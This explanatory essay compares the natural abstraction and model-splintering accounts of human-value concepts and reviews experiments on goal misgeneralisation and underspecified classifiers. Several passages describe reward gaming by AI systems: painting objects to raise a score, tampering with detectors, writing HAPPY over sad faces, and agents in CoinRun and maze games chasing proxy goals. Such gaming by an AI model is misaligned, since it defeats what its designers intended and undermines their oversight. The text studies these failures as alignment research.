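# Whether the concepts behind human values are natural abstractions or splinter in new situations

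## The question and the two hypotheses

People state what they want in ordinary concepts such as happiness, honour, harm and person. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, has to rely on those concepts, and its researchers have two different accounts of what they are. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), is the claim that the structure of the world leads many kinds of learner, human or not, to the same concepts. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the other account, model splintering, in 2020. In his view, such concepts are bundles of features that happened to occur together, and they break up when circumstances change or when a learner finds a better way to describe the world.

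Suppose people tell an AI system to increase happiness. The system has learned the word from ordinary human lives, in which happy people smile, say they are happy, tend to have friends and good health, and remember what they did that morning. Then it encounters minds without continuity of experience, such as programs that run for a minute and carry nothing over to the next run. Some of these minds report that they are happy. Does the word apply to them, and would any fact settle the question?

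Armstrong replied in 2020 that a question like this has no answer. The features that usually accompany one another no longer do, so people will have to choose which of them to keep calling happiness. He thought some choices were better than others (statues of happy people should not count, and neither should stories about them), but he still considered it a choice. His *Reward splintering for AI design* uses a more realistic example, people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new lasting memories. His instinct is to count them as happy under a somewhat broader definition, and to find another term for an algorithm that prints "I am happy" forever. He also points out that the definition matters a great deal once an AI has happiness as a goal, because if people decide that amnesiacs lack "true" happiness, the AI is free to sacrifice theirs to its other aims.

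Someone who accepts the natural abstraction hypothesis can hope to learn more by investigating the world. If happiness is a real regularity that accounts for the smiles, the reports and the brain chemistry together, then we can investigate whether the one-minute programs have it fully, partly or not at all. Wentworth does not discuss this case. His examples of things that people care about are trees, cars and other humans, and he covers happiness only through his general claim that natural abstractions are the same concepts that human values take as inputs.

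### Basic terms

A *world model* consists of the variables a learner uses to describe the world and the predictions it makes with them. The variables alone are called an *ontology*. In the model of a gas taught in school, the variables are pressure, volume, temperature and amount, and a law gives any one of them from the other three. Each variable is a *feature*, meaning a property the model tracks, such as a smile in a model of people.

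A *latent variable* is one that a learner never observes directly but infers because it explains what the learner does observe. A teacher, for example, infers a pupil's ability from test answers. Happiness is also latent, and Wentworth describes human values in general as a function of people's latent variables. This makes values awkward to teach. *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, an essay on the statistics of such inference, discusses the problems that arise when one cares about the latent variable itself but can observe only other variables. A teacher who predicts a pupil's next test score can check the prediction against the result, but can't check an estimate of the pupil's ability that way.

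A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a learner trained on and those it is later given, as when a system that learned to recognise cows from photographs taken in pastures is shown a cow on a beach. A *refinement* is a new world model that covers everything the old one covered and is better by some criterion, often because it makes more distinctions. For example, Van der Waals's equation refines the school model of a gas by including the volume of the molecules. It predicts slightly different behaviour for a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen, which the school model treats as the same.

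A distribution shift changes the cases, while a refinement changes the learner's description of them, and the cases themselves may stay the same. Armstrong puts the two on one continuum in an interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). A car in a new colour is at one end, where only one extension of the old concept makes sense (it is still a car). A change of ontology is at the other end, where it may be quite unclear what to do.

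### Armstrong's account

Armstrong writes in *Reward splintering for AI design* that most descriptive labels describe "collections of correlated features, rather than fundamental concepts". He likens happiness to the g factor in intelligence research, which psychologists explicitly define as a correlation between abilities at different mental tasks. Such a label is useful as long as its features stay correlated. When they no longer do, the label applies less well, which is called *model splintering* (defined formally in the next section). If someone has used the label to define a goal, the goal also applies less well, which is called value splintering.

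A correlation can fail for more than one reason. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer Armstrong co-wrote, emphasizes changes in the world and describes shifts in features and concepts over time as ubiquitous. In the gas example, the correlation fails because the learner finds out more about a world that has stayed the same. Armstrong adds a cause specific to powerful systems, which can break a correlation through their own actions. For example, an AI meant to enforce the law trains in a setting where the law is fixed, or at least changed by someone else. If the AI gains enough influence over what the law is, "enforce the law" no longer specifies a single aim.

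Concepts don't always splinter. The concept of energy in relativity is clearly continuous with the older one, and Armstrong said on AXRP that in physics an old concept often has only one real successor. The everyday idea of temperature, as in "it feels hot today", had two: the physicist's quantity (the derivative of energy with respect to entropy) and the neuroscientist's account of how heat feels. Features that have diverged can also be linked later by a shared explanation. For example, a system with separate rewards for happy citizens and for an enforced law might learn that human approval lies behind both, which would give it a rule for cases where the two conflict.

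He is less pessimistic about morality than the word "splintering" suggests. He denies that human value has a true essence to discover, and concludes from this that theory can neither guarantee success nor rule it out. His favourite example of success is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. That path went well beyond what the writers of the phrase intended, but he finds it relatively straight in hindsight.

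### Wentworth's account

Wentworth divides his hypothesis into three claims. The first, *abstractability*, is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. The second, *human-compatibility*, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, *convergence*, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use roughly the same summaries. He regards the first two as empirical and the third as more mathematical, and would like theorems for it.

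Wentworth's examples are mostly mechanical. A gear contains an enormous number of moving atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox takes only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. When balls bounce without friction in a closed box, chaos magnifies the slightest uncertainty about their positions, so information about where they started is soon lost. Only the energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box last. An early scientist who wonders what determines a sled's speed has billions of variables to consider, including the phase of the moon and any curses on the hill, but controlling perhaps a dozen of them gives the same speed every time. Wentworth thinks something similar must be true quite generally for science to work as well as it does.

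Very different kinds of learners can come to share small summaries because they need to predict similar things, since most of the fine detail in a distant object never reaches them in a form they could use. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a restatement and critique of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction but not the movement of each hair, and the same would be true of an animal with quite different purposes. Later sections cover the mathematics behind this, which rests on information that many parts of a system carry at once.

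Chan, Lang and Jenner also clarify two points that the short version leaves vague. First, learners need not all have the same concepts. One may track a gear's speed and another its temperature, as long as both draw on the same limited set of concepts, which excludes the exact motion of a particular atom. Second, this set must be roughly discrete. If learners could just as well track any weighted blend of speed and temperature, the possible concepts would form a continuous range, and examples could never single one out. At that time, Wentworth provisionally defined learners as "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which include both brains and neural networks.

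Wentworth's claim about human concepts varies in strength. His post opens by identifying the summaries with "exactly" the concepts that people typically use, but in a set of slides that refers readers to the post, he claims this for "most human concepts". The difference matters for values because the version in the slides would still be true if that majority included trees and gears but not honour, which could easily be the case.

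The two accounts come closest to contradicting each other over what Armstrong, too, calls the natural joints of reality. He thinks a good concept follows these joints, but he also thinks they change with place, time and subject. Nationality is a far vaguer category than eye colour, yet it is far more useful to a historian, while eye colour is far more useful to a geneticist. Wentworth could answer that historians and geneticists study different things and so select different concepts from one fixed set. That answer works for describing the world, but it works less well for values, because "increase happiness" does not specify which science it belongs to.

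### Convergence and stability

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from confusing two properties. *Convergence* means that different learners form the same concept. *Stability* means that a concept still classifies cases clearly after a distribution shift or a refinement. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws a similar distinction using an analogy from biology. Sharks and dolphins have nearly the same shape because both had to swim fast, but the likeness also depends on both having a spine. Squid, which have no spine, live in the same water and look nothing like them. Similarly, learners may reach the same concept under shared pressures, but that agreement can break when the architecture or the training changes.

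Since a concept can have either property without the other, there are four combinations.

Arithmetic is both convergent and stable. According to the essay, aliens would probably have it too, and 3 + 2 = 5 holds for photons as well as sheep.

A concept can be stable without being convergent. For example, a learner might track three times a gear's speed plus half its temperature. This quantity has a definite value for every gear in every condition, but no other learner has a reason to use it.

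The everyday concept of temperature is the reverse case. People everywhere agree about hot and cold days, so the concept converges, at least among humans. Yet it splits in two for anyone who learns enough physics and neuroscience. On a cold day, a metal bench feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature, so "which is colder?" has one answer for the physical quantity and another for the sensation. This is an uncomfortable case for the natural abstraction side in particular, because the temperature of a gas is its standard example of success. The physical quantity may well be as natural as Wentworth thinks, but someone who wants a warm seat cares about how warm it feels.

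Some concepts are neither shared between learners nor carried over intact to new situations. McCoy, Min and Linzen found in 2019, as Chan, Lang and Jenner report, that separate training runs of the language model BERT generalise differently to later tasks. The runs therefore did not all learn one shared concept that carried over intact.

In practice it can be hard to tell these apart. Ordinary image classifiers agree with people about photographs of apples, but a change to the pixels that a person hardly sees is enough to make them confidently label an apple "toaster". *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes this to show that the classifier had a somewhat different concept from the start, which matched the human concept on natural images. If that is right, agreement on familiar cases is weak evidence for convergence and even weaker evidence for stability.

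Wentworth's three sub-claims are about convergence and do not mention stability. Armstrong's account is about stability and would be unaffected if every mind bundled the same features together, so both could be right about most concepts. Deciding what the AI should do about the one-minute programs requires knowing whether *value-relevant* concepts, those that a statement of what people want depends on, have both properties. Even many results about trees and gears might not show whether happiness, harm and person do. Both men regard their question as mainly one for experiment.

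In a footnote to his 2020 account, Armstrong called splintering "more the opposite of an abstraction", because it signals that the old summary's features are no longer enough. An abstraction drops detail on the assumption that nothing of interest depends on it, and splintering is the discovery that something now does. His slides on *"Generalised" models* treat coarse-graining, which maps many situations to one, as the mirror image of refinement, which maps one to many. But the relation is not exact, which is why he wrote "more the opposite". A refinement can also add a high-level feature, such as an emotional state, while keeping all the neurons in the model, and many refinements add detail without upsetting any concept.

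If value-relevant concepts are both shared and stable, designers could look for the concept of happiness already in a system's world model and make that the system's target. *Convergence of abstractions*, a research group's outline of its work, describes this step as possibly a key stage in alignment but far from a sufficient plan. If the concepts splinter, a system can follow its instructions exactly and still bring about a world that nobody would have chosen, so its designers must also get it to detect when a word no longer clearly applies, and then to ask or hold back.

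## How a concept splinters when a world model is refined

Armstrong's 2020 account formally defines "splintering". To do this, he needed a description of world models broad enough to cover a theory of gases, a neural network and a person's everyday picture of other people. He noticed that all three let someone who knows some facts work out others, at least with some probability.

He writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features. E is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to hold. For Newtonian mechanics, E excludes extreme speeds and very strong gravity. Q is a probability distribution over E that gives the probability that the environment belongs to one set, given that it belongs to another. In the school model of a gas, F contains the four variables, E contains ordinary conditions, and Q is the gas law.

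The features in F are bare labels. Formally, a temperature and the frequency of a beam of light are both just positive numbers, so F alone can't distinguish them. Most of the distinction comes from Q, because only temperature has the right relationship to pressure and volume. A concept in this scheme gets much of its meaning from its correlations with other concepts, so it matters a lot when those correlations fail.

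Armstrong compares each imperfect model with the next imperfect one and, for practical reasons, leaves out any perfect model that both might approximate. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computer program that could be producing its observations, would get from classical to quantum physics without trouble. It would shift probability from some programs to others, as it does after every observation, and nothing in the algorithm would mark this shift as a possible danger to a goal. By contrast, the change is easy to find when a model lists its features.

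### Refinements and refactorings

For M′ = {F′, E′, Q′} to be a refinement of the old model M, Armstrong requires a map, q, from some part of E′ back to E that reaches every environment in E. In the gas example, q ignores the size of the molecules, so it sends a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen, at the same temperature and pressure, to the same old environment, a litre of gas. The map also lets us compare the two models' predictions, because any probability that M gives for old environments has a counterpart in M′ for the new environments that q sends to them.

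A refinement can change any of the three parts. Replacing the angle in an earlier law of refraction with its sine improves only Q. Moving a system from its training examples to a wider world enlarges E but leaves F unchanged. Adding electromagnetism to Newtonian mechanics enlarges F.

Suppose a reward R depends on the old features, and we want to restate it in terms of the new ones. A *refactoring* of R is a reward R′ on the new features that gives each new environment the same score as its old counterpart: R′(e′) = R(q(e′)). E′ may also contain environments with no old counterpart, where q is undefined, and R′ can take any value on these.

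### Ten rubes and five odd ones

Armstrong's main example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher. A factory handles two kinds of object: rubes, which are smooth red cubes that don't glow in the dark, and bleggs, which are furred blue eggs that do. Color, shape, texture and glow each take two values, so sixteen kinds of object are conceivable, but the factory contains only two.

Suppose it holds ten rubes and any number of bleggs, and the original reward counts red objects, so the score is 10. Counting smooth objects also gives 10, as does giving a quarter of a point for each of the features red, smooth, cube and dark. Armstrong also offers the formula cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red, which gives 10 + 5 + 5 − 10 = 10 even though it subtracts a point for each red object. Any four weights that add up to 1 give the same score, because a rube has all four features and a blegg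 has none.

Then five furred rubes arrive. They are red, dark and cubic, but not smooth.

| Rule | Ten rubes | Ten rubes and five furred rubes | Ten rubes painted blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count red objects | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Count smooth objects | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Equal mix of the four features | 10 | 13.75 | 7.5 |
| Cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red | 10 | 12.5 | 20 |

Each furred rube adds 1 point under the first rule, 0 under the second, 0.75 under the equal mix and 0.5 under the odd formula (1 + 0 + 0.5 − 1). All four rules are refactorings of the original reward because they agree with it on every object it covered, so we can't tell from the old examples which rule is right.

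The last column shows what happens if someone paints the ten original rubes blue. The paint doubles the odd formula's score, so a system that maximised that formula would have a reason to paint the rubes itself. A system that counted red objects would score zero. But the odd formula does no harm as long as the correlations hold. Armstrong considers a system that uses it and sometimes sees only an object's colour. The system infers from Q that a red object is also smooth, dark and cubic, so it correctly gives the object one point.

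A concept splinters only when there are objects that mix features it used to separate, such as those of rubes and bleggs. New features alone aren't enough. If a better camera reveals that some rubes are reddish-purple and some bleggs bluish-purple, the reward can count red and reddish-purple objects together, and all refactorings still agree on every object in the factory.

The example also shows that two learners can classify every object in the training factory alike without using any of the same features. One might track only colour and shape, and the other only texture and glow. A furred rube would then look normal to the first learner and contradictory to the second.

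### Natural refactorings

Splintering has to mean more than two refactorings disagreeing somewhere, or every concept would splinter all the time. Armstrong shows this by adding one more rube that is normal in every way. "Count the red objects, except that one" is a refactoring of the original reward, because it gives the right score for every old case, but it disagrees with "count the red objects" about the new rube.

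He therefore restricts the definition to *natural* refactorings. A natural refactoring at least approximately matches the old reward on the old cases and is simple to define in terms of the new features. A refinement splinters a reward if the reward has several natural refactorings that differ by more than some tolerance. He treats a concept as a reward that equals 1 where the concept applies and 0 where it doesn't. The concept splinters if that reward does, and a model splinters if at least one of its features does.

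In the factory, "count red" and "count smooth" are about equally simple, but they give 15 and 10 with the furred rubes. The reward has therefore splintered, whether or not the equal mix is natural.

Whether a concept counts as splintered also depends on how much disagreement between the rules is tolerated. Armstrong imagines a world with a billion rubes, a trillion bleggs and a single furred rube. The two simple rules then differ by about one part in a billion, which counts as splintering only if the tolerance is zero. He prefers to treat splintering as a matter of degree. But the rarity of furred rubes gives little protection if a system can manufacture them.

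In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong proposes a later measure that accounts for what the system is able to do. It compares what the system could achieve by maximising each candidate reward separately with what it could achieve by maximising a weighted mix of them. Suppose a factory has material for ten objects, and one reward counts red objects while the other counts smooth ones, with equal weight in the mix. If the factory can make objects that are both red and smooth, it can score 10 on each reward and 10 on the mix, so the gap is zero. If red dye only holds on fur, it can still score 10 on either reward alone, but only 5 on the mix. When the gap passes some threshold, the system should conclude that its reward has splintered significantly.

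He distinguishes between when a concept splinters and when the goal that uses it splinters. His example is an AI that gets a reward when people click "I'm happy with that interaction". The AI later learns to detect smiles, and finds that in its past data people who smiled almost always clicked. The rewarded feature has already splintered, because the reward might depend on clicks, on smiles or on a mixture. The goal has not, because whatever increases clicks also increases smiles. The goal splinters only when the AI meets enough people who smile but leave without filling in the form, or who click at random out of boredom.

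### Three cases from physics

Moving from the ideal gas law to the Van der Waals equation refines the model and leaves the old concepts intact. Pressure, volume and temperature are still features of the new model, and a reward for keeping the pressure below some limit can be restated in an obvious way. In his slides, Armstrong makes this the first step of a chain that continues to models of bouncing atoms and then to quantum models. He explained on AXRP that such a step is a pure refinement if the atomic model gives exactly the probabilities of the gas law once the details are averaged out. Usually the probabilities differ slightly, which means the new model has also exposed an error in the old one.

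Total rest mass is one of his examples of a feature that does splinter. In Newtonian mechanics, the mass of a box of gas is the sum of the masses of its molecules, and heating the box doesn't change it. In special relativity, "total rest mass" could mean either of two quantities. The sum of the molecules' rest masses still doesn't change with heat, but the rest mass of the box as a whole rises very slightly, because the molecules' energy of motion contributes to it. At everyday temperatures, the difference is too small to measure on a kitchen scale.

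In 2022, however, AXRP host Daniel Filan asked Armstrong whether physicists could have carried energy and inertial mass into relativity in many ways, and Armstrong answered, "No, not really." The two statements are compatible if one successor is so much more useful to physicists that the other hardly counts as natural. The answer then depends on what "natural" means, even in a case where nobody disputes the physics.

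Temperature is a clearer example, and it splits into the physical quantity and the sensation. Suppose the reward is for cooling a room in summer. Running an electric fan earns nothing if the reward is based on the thermometer reading, but quite a lot if it is based on how the people in the room feel. Both definitions of the reward are simple and fit the old cases, so the reward has splintered.

Armstrong suspects that physics makes the problem look easier than it is. One can build a toy world in which concepts carry over well by starting with the final concepts and adding the everyday ones as approximations. Physics turned out to be like that, although it needn't have been. Even in physics, he sees no real continuation of the ancient elements of air and fire, although predictions made with them, such as that a rock tossed into a pond will sink, still hold. Filan replied that he still talks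 about air and fire, and that people mostly agree about which of the things around them are air. Armstrong asked whether that would still be true on another planet.

### Why each new model goes back to the training environment

Refactoring is transitive. If one reward restates the original and a second restates the first, the second also restates the original, since it gives the same score in every old case. *Natural* refactoring is not necessarily transitive.

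Suppose that in training every red object is a cube and every blue object is an egg, while in the wider world colour and shape are independent. When a system that detects only colour enters the wider world, the natural way to extend its reward is to keep counting red objects. When the system then learns to detect shape, the natural extension is again to count red objects, since that is what it has been doing, and at each step there seems to be no other choice.

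But if someone compares the final model, which includes both colour and shape, directly with the training examples, they will find that the examples fit a reward for red objects and a reward for cubes equally well. The system did not detect this ambiguity because it first encountered red eggs when it could not distinguish them from red cubes. By the time it could, its rule was already to count red objects.

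Armstrong therefore wants a system to compare each new model with a model of the training environment, not just with the latest version of its own reward. This also lets it discover problems in features that nobody had considered. In the original story, rubes contain palladium and bleggs contain vanadium. Suppose that neither a sorting system nor its supervisor looks inside a rube during training. The system later learns about the metals and finds that many rubes elsewhere contain vanadium. When it checks its model of the training environment, it finds that every rube there had palladium, so its reward may have depended on the metal all along.

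A feature that never varied in training is harder to deal with. If an AI learns to tell happy humans from sad ones, all its examples are human, so nothing in the reward prevents it from replacing people with cheerful robots. Armstrong suggests adding a term that penalises environments that are improbable under the training model's Q, but admits that it is almost certainly too strict. The date is also a feature, for example, and every date after training is new, so someone would have to list the features that are allowed to change.

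### Grue and the blockchain

The rule that excludes one particular rube is a version of a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is *grue* if it is examined before a certain future date and found to be green, or if it is not examined by then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so past observations support "the next emerald will be green" and "the next emerald will be grue" equally well, even though the second means blue if the next emerald is first examined after that date.

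Filan put a modern version to Armstrong on AXRP. The Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of all transactions in that currency, is longer almost every day than it has ever been. Any concept could continue as usual when the next block arrives, or flip into its opposite. Filan asked whether this means that splintering happens all the time.

Armstrong said that splintering is "constantly happening". The number of possible ways to continue a concept is always huge and growing, but the number of useful and acceptable ones is not. He first suggested combining the candidates cautiously, for example by adding up their logarithms, so that no single one is neglected. This works for some conflicts, such as the one between liberty and freedom from pain, where nobody knows the right balance but many balances would give a very good world.

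Cautious combination doesn't work when one continuation of a value reverses another. Filan's example was his own bank balance, which he wants to be high. He might always want it high, or he might want it low once the blockchain reaches a certain length. After that point, nothing counts as good under both continuations, so there is no compromise to find. Armstrong conceded that cautious combination was a placeholder and that it fails for strictly opposed values. He argued instead that if Filan were going to change his mind at some date, there should be a trace of it in what he says or does, and that without one we should ignore the possibility, as scientists ignore grue.

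Filan asked how anyone would program that. One of Armstrong's answers was that strange continuations cancel out, since for each one in which a person suddenly cares in the opposite direction, there is another in which the person cares twice as much. But if an extra dollar is worth 1 today, a flip makes it worth −1 and a doubling makes it worth 2, so the average is 0.5. It would take a tripling to bring the average back to 1. More importantly, the weights balance around today's value only if "no change" is already the default, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. Filan objected more simply that the average of a value and its opposite is zero, so a system that averaged them would stop caring about anything.

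Armstrong agreed that this is the problem of induction again, and that a solution needs a prior that favors some continuations over others. He suggested basing it partly on simplicity, though he did not want to rely on that much. He also pointed to the rest of human values, which contain almost no sudden reversals, so a reversal in one of them would be surprising. Another source is people's meta-preferences, their preferences about what their own preferences should be like. Most people would say they don't want their values to flip when the blockchain gets longer.

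This seems a sound reply to the objection that grue makes the whole idea useless, because the same puzzle affects every prediction about emeralds, and scientists make those predictions anyway.

Appealing to meta-preferences still leaves the definition incomplete, because people state them in words, and those words could flip at the next block too. Some preference for simple continuations has to come first. The 2020 definition uses the word "simply" without defining it, as Armstrong points out. *Reward splintering for AI design* scores each candidate reward by its closeness to the labelled examples and by its complexity, but doesn't specify how to measure complexity.

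Whether a concept counts as splintered can depend on the choice of measure. Goodman observed that someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green", so neither vocabulary is simpler in itself. Armstrong similarly argues that it matters a great deal whether a new feature is "temperature" or "divergence from standard temperatures". If Wentworth is right that the world's structure favours some features over others, that structure might determine which measure to use.

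The simplest continuation is also not always the right one. A commenter on the 2020 account imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave these two alone, although "sort every rube except that one" has the same form as the rule Armstrong wanted to exclude. The robot can get this right only if its world model includes enough about the factory to represent what a display case is for.

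Armstrong continued the mathematics in a short sequence of posts, which replaces the map q with looser relations between models. His slides list remaining problems, including that features and improvements to Q did not fit well into the new version. He said on AXRP that the formalism is so general that one can easily construct examples where concepts carry over and examples where they don't. He wasn't sure it was useful except as a tool for thinking.

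### New cases and new features

Another commenter objected that Armstrong had treated distribution shift and splintering as the same thing. Suppose that a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using only pictures of black cats and white dogs, and so learns to go by colour. It fails when someone shows it a white cat, but its features (F) and probabilities (Q) are the same as before. On this view, the classifier has undergone a distribution shift, because only its inputs have changed, and splintering happens only when a system changes its own features. Most neural networks never change F in this sense, since all their learning takes place in the parameters that represent Q.

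The formalism can express the difference, because the white cat enlarges E and leaves F unchanged. Armstrong asked why the difference mattered, since what helps with one problem may help with the other. The commenter answered that the two problems are prevented differently. Designers can guard against new cases by improving the system's surroundings or having it detect when those surroundings change, whereas guarding against new features can involve restricting how the system revises its own model. The commenter agreed that once things have gone wrong, the remedies may be much the same, such as switching the system off. Armstrong was more interested in what a system could do for itself while it was still running.

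The commenter also proposed preventing splintering by defining the reward only on features that every later model will keep, such as the readings of physical sensors. This reward stays well defined, but it may resolve the ambiguity wrongly. Armstrong describes a sorting system that models five properties of the objects and, separately, its detectors' five reports of them. In training, the reports always match the properties. A reward defined on the reports would stay well defined through every later refinement, but the system could maximise it by tampering with its detectors.

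## Splintering in trained classifiers and game-playing agents

In Armstrong's factory, several rules classified every training example correctly and gave different answers only on objects like the furred rube. Researchers can create the same situation for a real neural network by training it on examples where two features always occur together, then testing it on examples where they don't. Its behaviour in the test shows which feature it had been using.

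### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) to train an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent got 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. In the test, the researchers put it at random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

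They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for in training. In Armstrong's terms, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" were both natural ways to extend the reward, and they first diverged in the test levels. The agent still collected some coins because many lay in its path. But it did slightly better than an agent that treated the coin as invisible, so it may not have ignored the coin entirely.

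Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it in the test, and a larger share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the original failure and reports another way to prevent it. Agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. A few exceptions in training can therefore be enough to rule out the wrong goal, but someone has to know which exceptions to include.

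Langosco and colleagues also looked at what the agent had learned in place of "get the coin". The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin there made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor and critic had trained on the same levels with the same reward but had learned different substitutes for the coin. That counts a little against convergence, though nothing in training had required either part to distinguish "further right" from "next to the wall".

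### Mazes, keys and chests

Some correlations are harder to break. In another experiment, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it kept going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained mice with the cheese placed anywhere in progressively larger regions around the corner. The mice did better but still used location as a cue until the region was quite large.

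A second maze experiment comes closest to the rubes and bleggs. In training, the agent got a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line. The test maze instead contained a yellow gem and a red line, and the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials (excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to get there). Langosco and colleagues count this as misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted lines rather than gems. The training mazes don't settle that, so the 89% measures the network's bias towards colour over shape rather than its error rate.

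The two features don't have to coincide perfectly in training, either. In one game, an agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth looking for keys. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless, and sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. Langosco and colleagues compare this with human evolution, which selected for number of descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

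### Equal scores, different rules

Classifiers have the same problem even without a goal or reward. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described it in 2020 as *underspecification*: training data can leave many rules equally good, so models with equal test scores may diverge once conditions change. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) states the problem in terms of the set of all classifiers whose error on the training distribution is at most some small number ε. Any two members of this set give nearly the same answers on cases like those in training, so more cases of that kind, including those in an ordinary test set, can't show which member is right.

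A medical example comes from earlier research. In a collection of chest X-rays, many of the patients with pneumothorax (air around the lung) already had a thin drain in the chest to treat it. Because of this unintended correlation, a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. It then does worse on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

When several features are each enough to classify the training data, networks tend to rely on the simplest, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. Lee and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures that each combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. In training, a zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. The test pictures mixed digits and photographs freely, and the correct answer depended on the photograph. Classifiers trained with the standard method or with either of two methods designed to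 resist misleading correlations got no more than about 50% right, the score expected from reading only the digit.

### Two digits and a smiling face

Many rules can fit the same set of labels. On AXRP, Armstrong gave an example in which each picture shows two handwritten digits, one above the other. A pair of zeros is labeled "zero", and a pair of ones is labeled "one". People see two features here, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the upper left curve of the top zero would also be enough to tell the classes apart, as would almost any other piece of either digit. Armstrong counts hundreds of features that fit the labels.

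New pictures can reduce that number even if nobody labels them. If many of them show a zero above a one, or a one above a zero, the useful division is between the top and bottom digits. If they show digits whose left and right halves don't match, the useful division is between those halves. The two halves of a zero therefore count as one feature only as long as they appear together in the data, and a learner with different data could divide the same pictures differently. If Wentworth is right, though, most learners encounter much the same separations in the world.

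Aligned AI, Armstrong's company, built a benchmark on a slightly richer case. Its labelled photographs show smiling people with the word HAPPY written across them and unsmiling people with the word SAD. The unlabelled photographs also include smiling people with the word SAD and unsmiling people with the word HAPPY. The task is to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, because the labels fit both and the designers might want either. Armstrong describes this as a toy model of an AI that corrupts its own reward. A system that can edit the text can write HAPPY across a sad face. When the word and expression conflicted in a tenth of the unlabelled photographs, an early version of the company's method got 92.5% right, compared with the 75% that a mostly random method can get.

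### Training classifiers to disagree

Franklin and colleagues use the term *concept extrapolation* for safely extending a concept defined in one context to a more general one. In the main experimental approach, a system learns several classifiers that all fit the labels but disagree about unlabelled cases from the new setting, and a person then helps it choose among them.

DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, does this with a single network. The network has a shared body that extracts features from a picture, and two or more *heads*, small classifiers that each give their own answer. Suppose the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, and the unlabelled ones include cows in the desert. Training minimises

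Σ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ B(fᵢ)

Here L(fᵢ) is the error of head i on the labelled pictures. I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures, which is zero when knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. B(fᵢ) penalises a head whose answers are in the wrong overall proportions, for example one that classifies every unlabelled picture as a cow. The two λs are weights. Training on this loss can produce one head that classifies animals and another that classifies backgrounds.

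Lee and colleagues aim for independent answers rather than opposite ones because one head could contradict the other on every new picture while using exactly the same feature.

A person labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the system keeps the head that gets most of these right. A single labelled picture of a cow in the desert might be enough. Lee and colleagues also suggest choosing a head by comparing the parts of a picture each one relies on, which needs no new labels.

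Their main test used pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. They removed every training picture in which the bird and the background didn't match, then measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis scored 82.4%. Two ordinary networks trained separately scored 34.8%, and applying the selection step to them raised this only to 36.0%, because independent training had not produced a useful alternative to select. On the pictures that combined digits with photographs, DivDis scored over 75%.

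The method did less well on celebrity photographs in which the misleading correlation was strong but not complete. It scored 55.0% on the worst group, while a rival method scored 81.1% with labels that identified the groups and 40.6% without them.

### How much should the classifiers disagree?

*Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced another method, D-BAT, which trains one network normally and then trains a second to disagree with it on the unlabelled data. It also works on some datasets where the misleading feature matches the label in every example.

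Both methods build in an assumption about how often the expression and the word conflict in the new setting. Suppose they conflict in only 10 of 100 unlabelled happy-faces pictures. The right pair of classifiers disagrees on those 10 and agrees on the other 90. Both methods penalise this pair, because DivDis pushes towards independence, which for evenly balanced answers means disagreeing on about 50 pictures, and D-BAT pushes towards disagreement on all 100.

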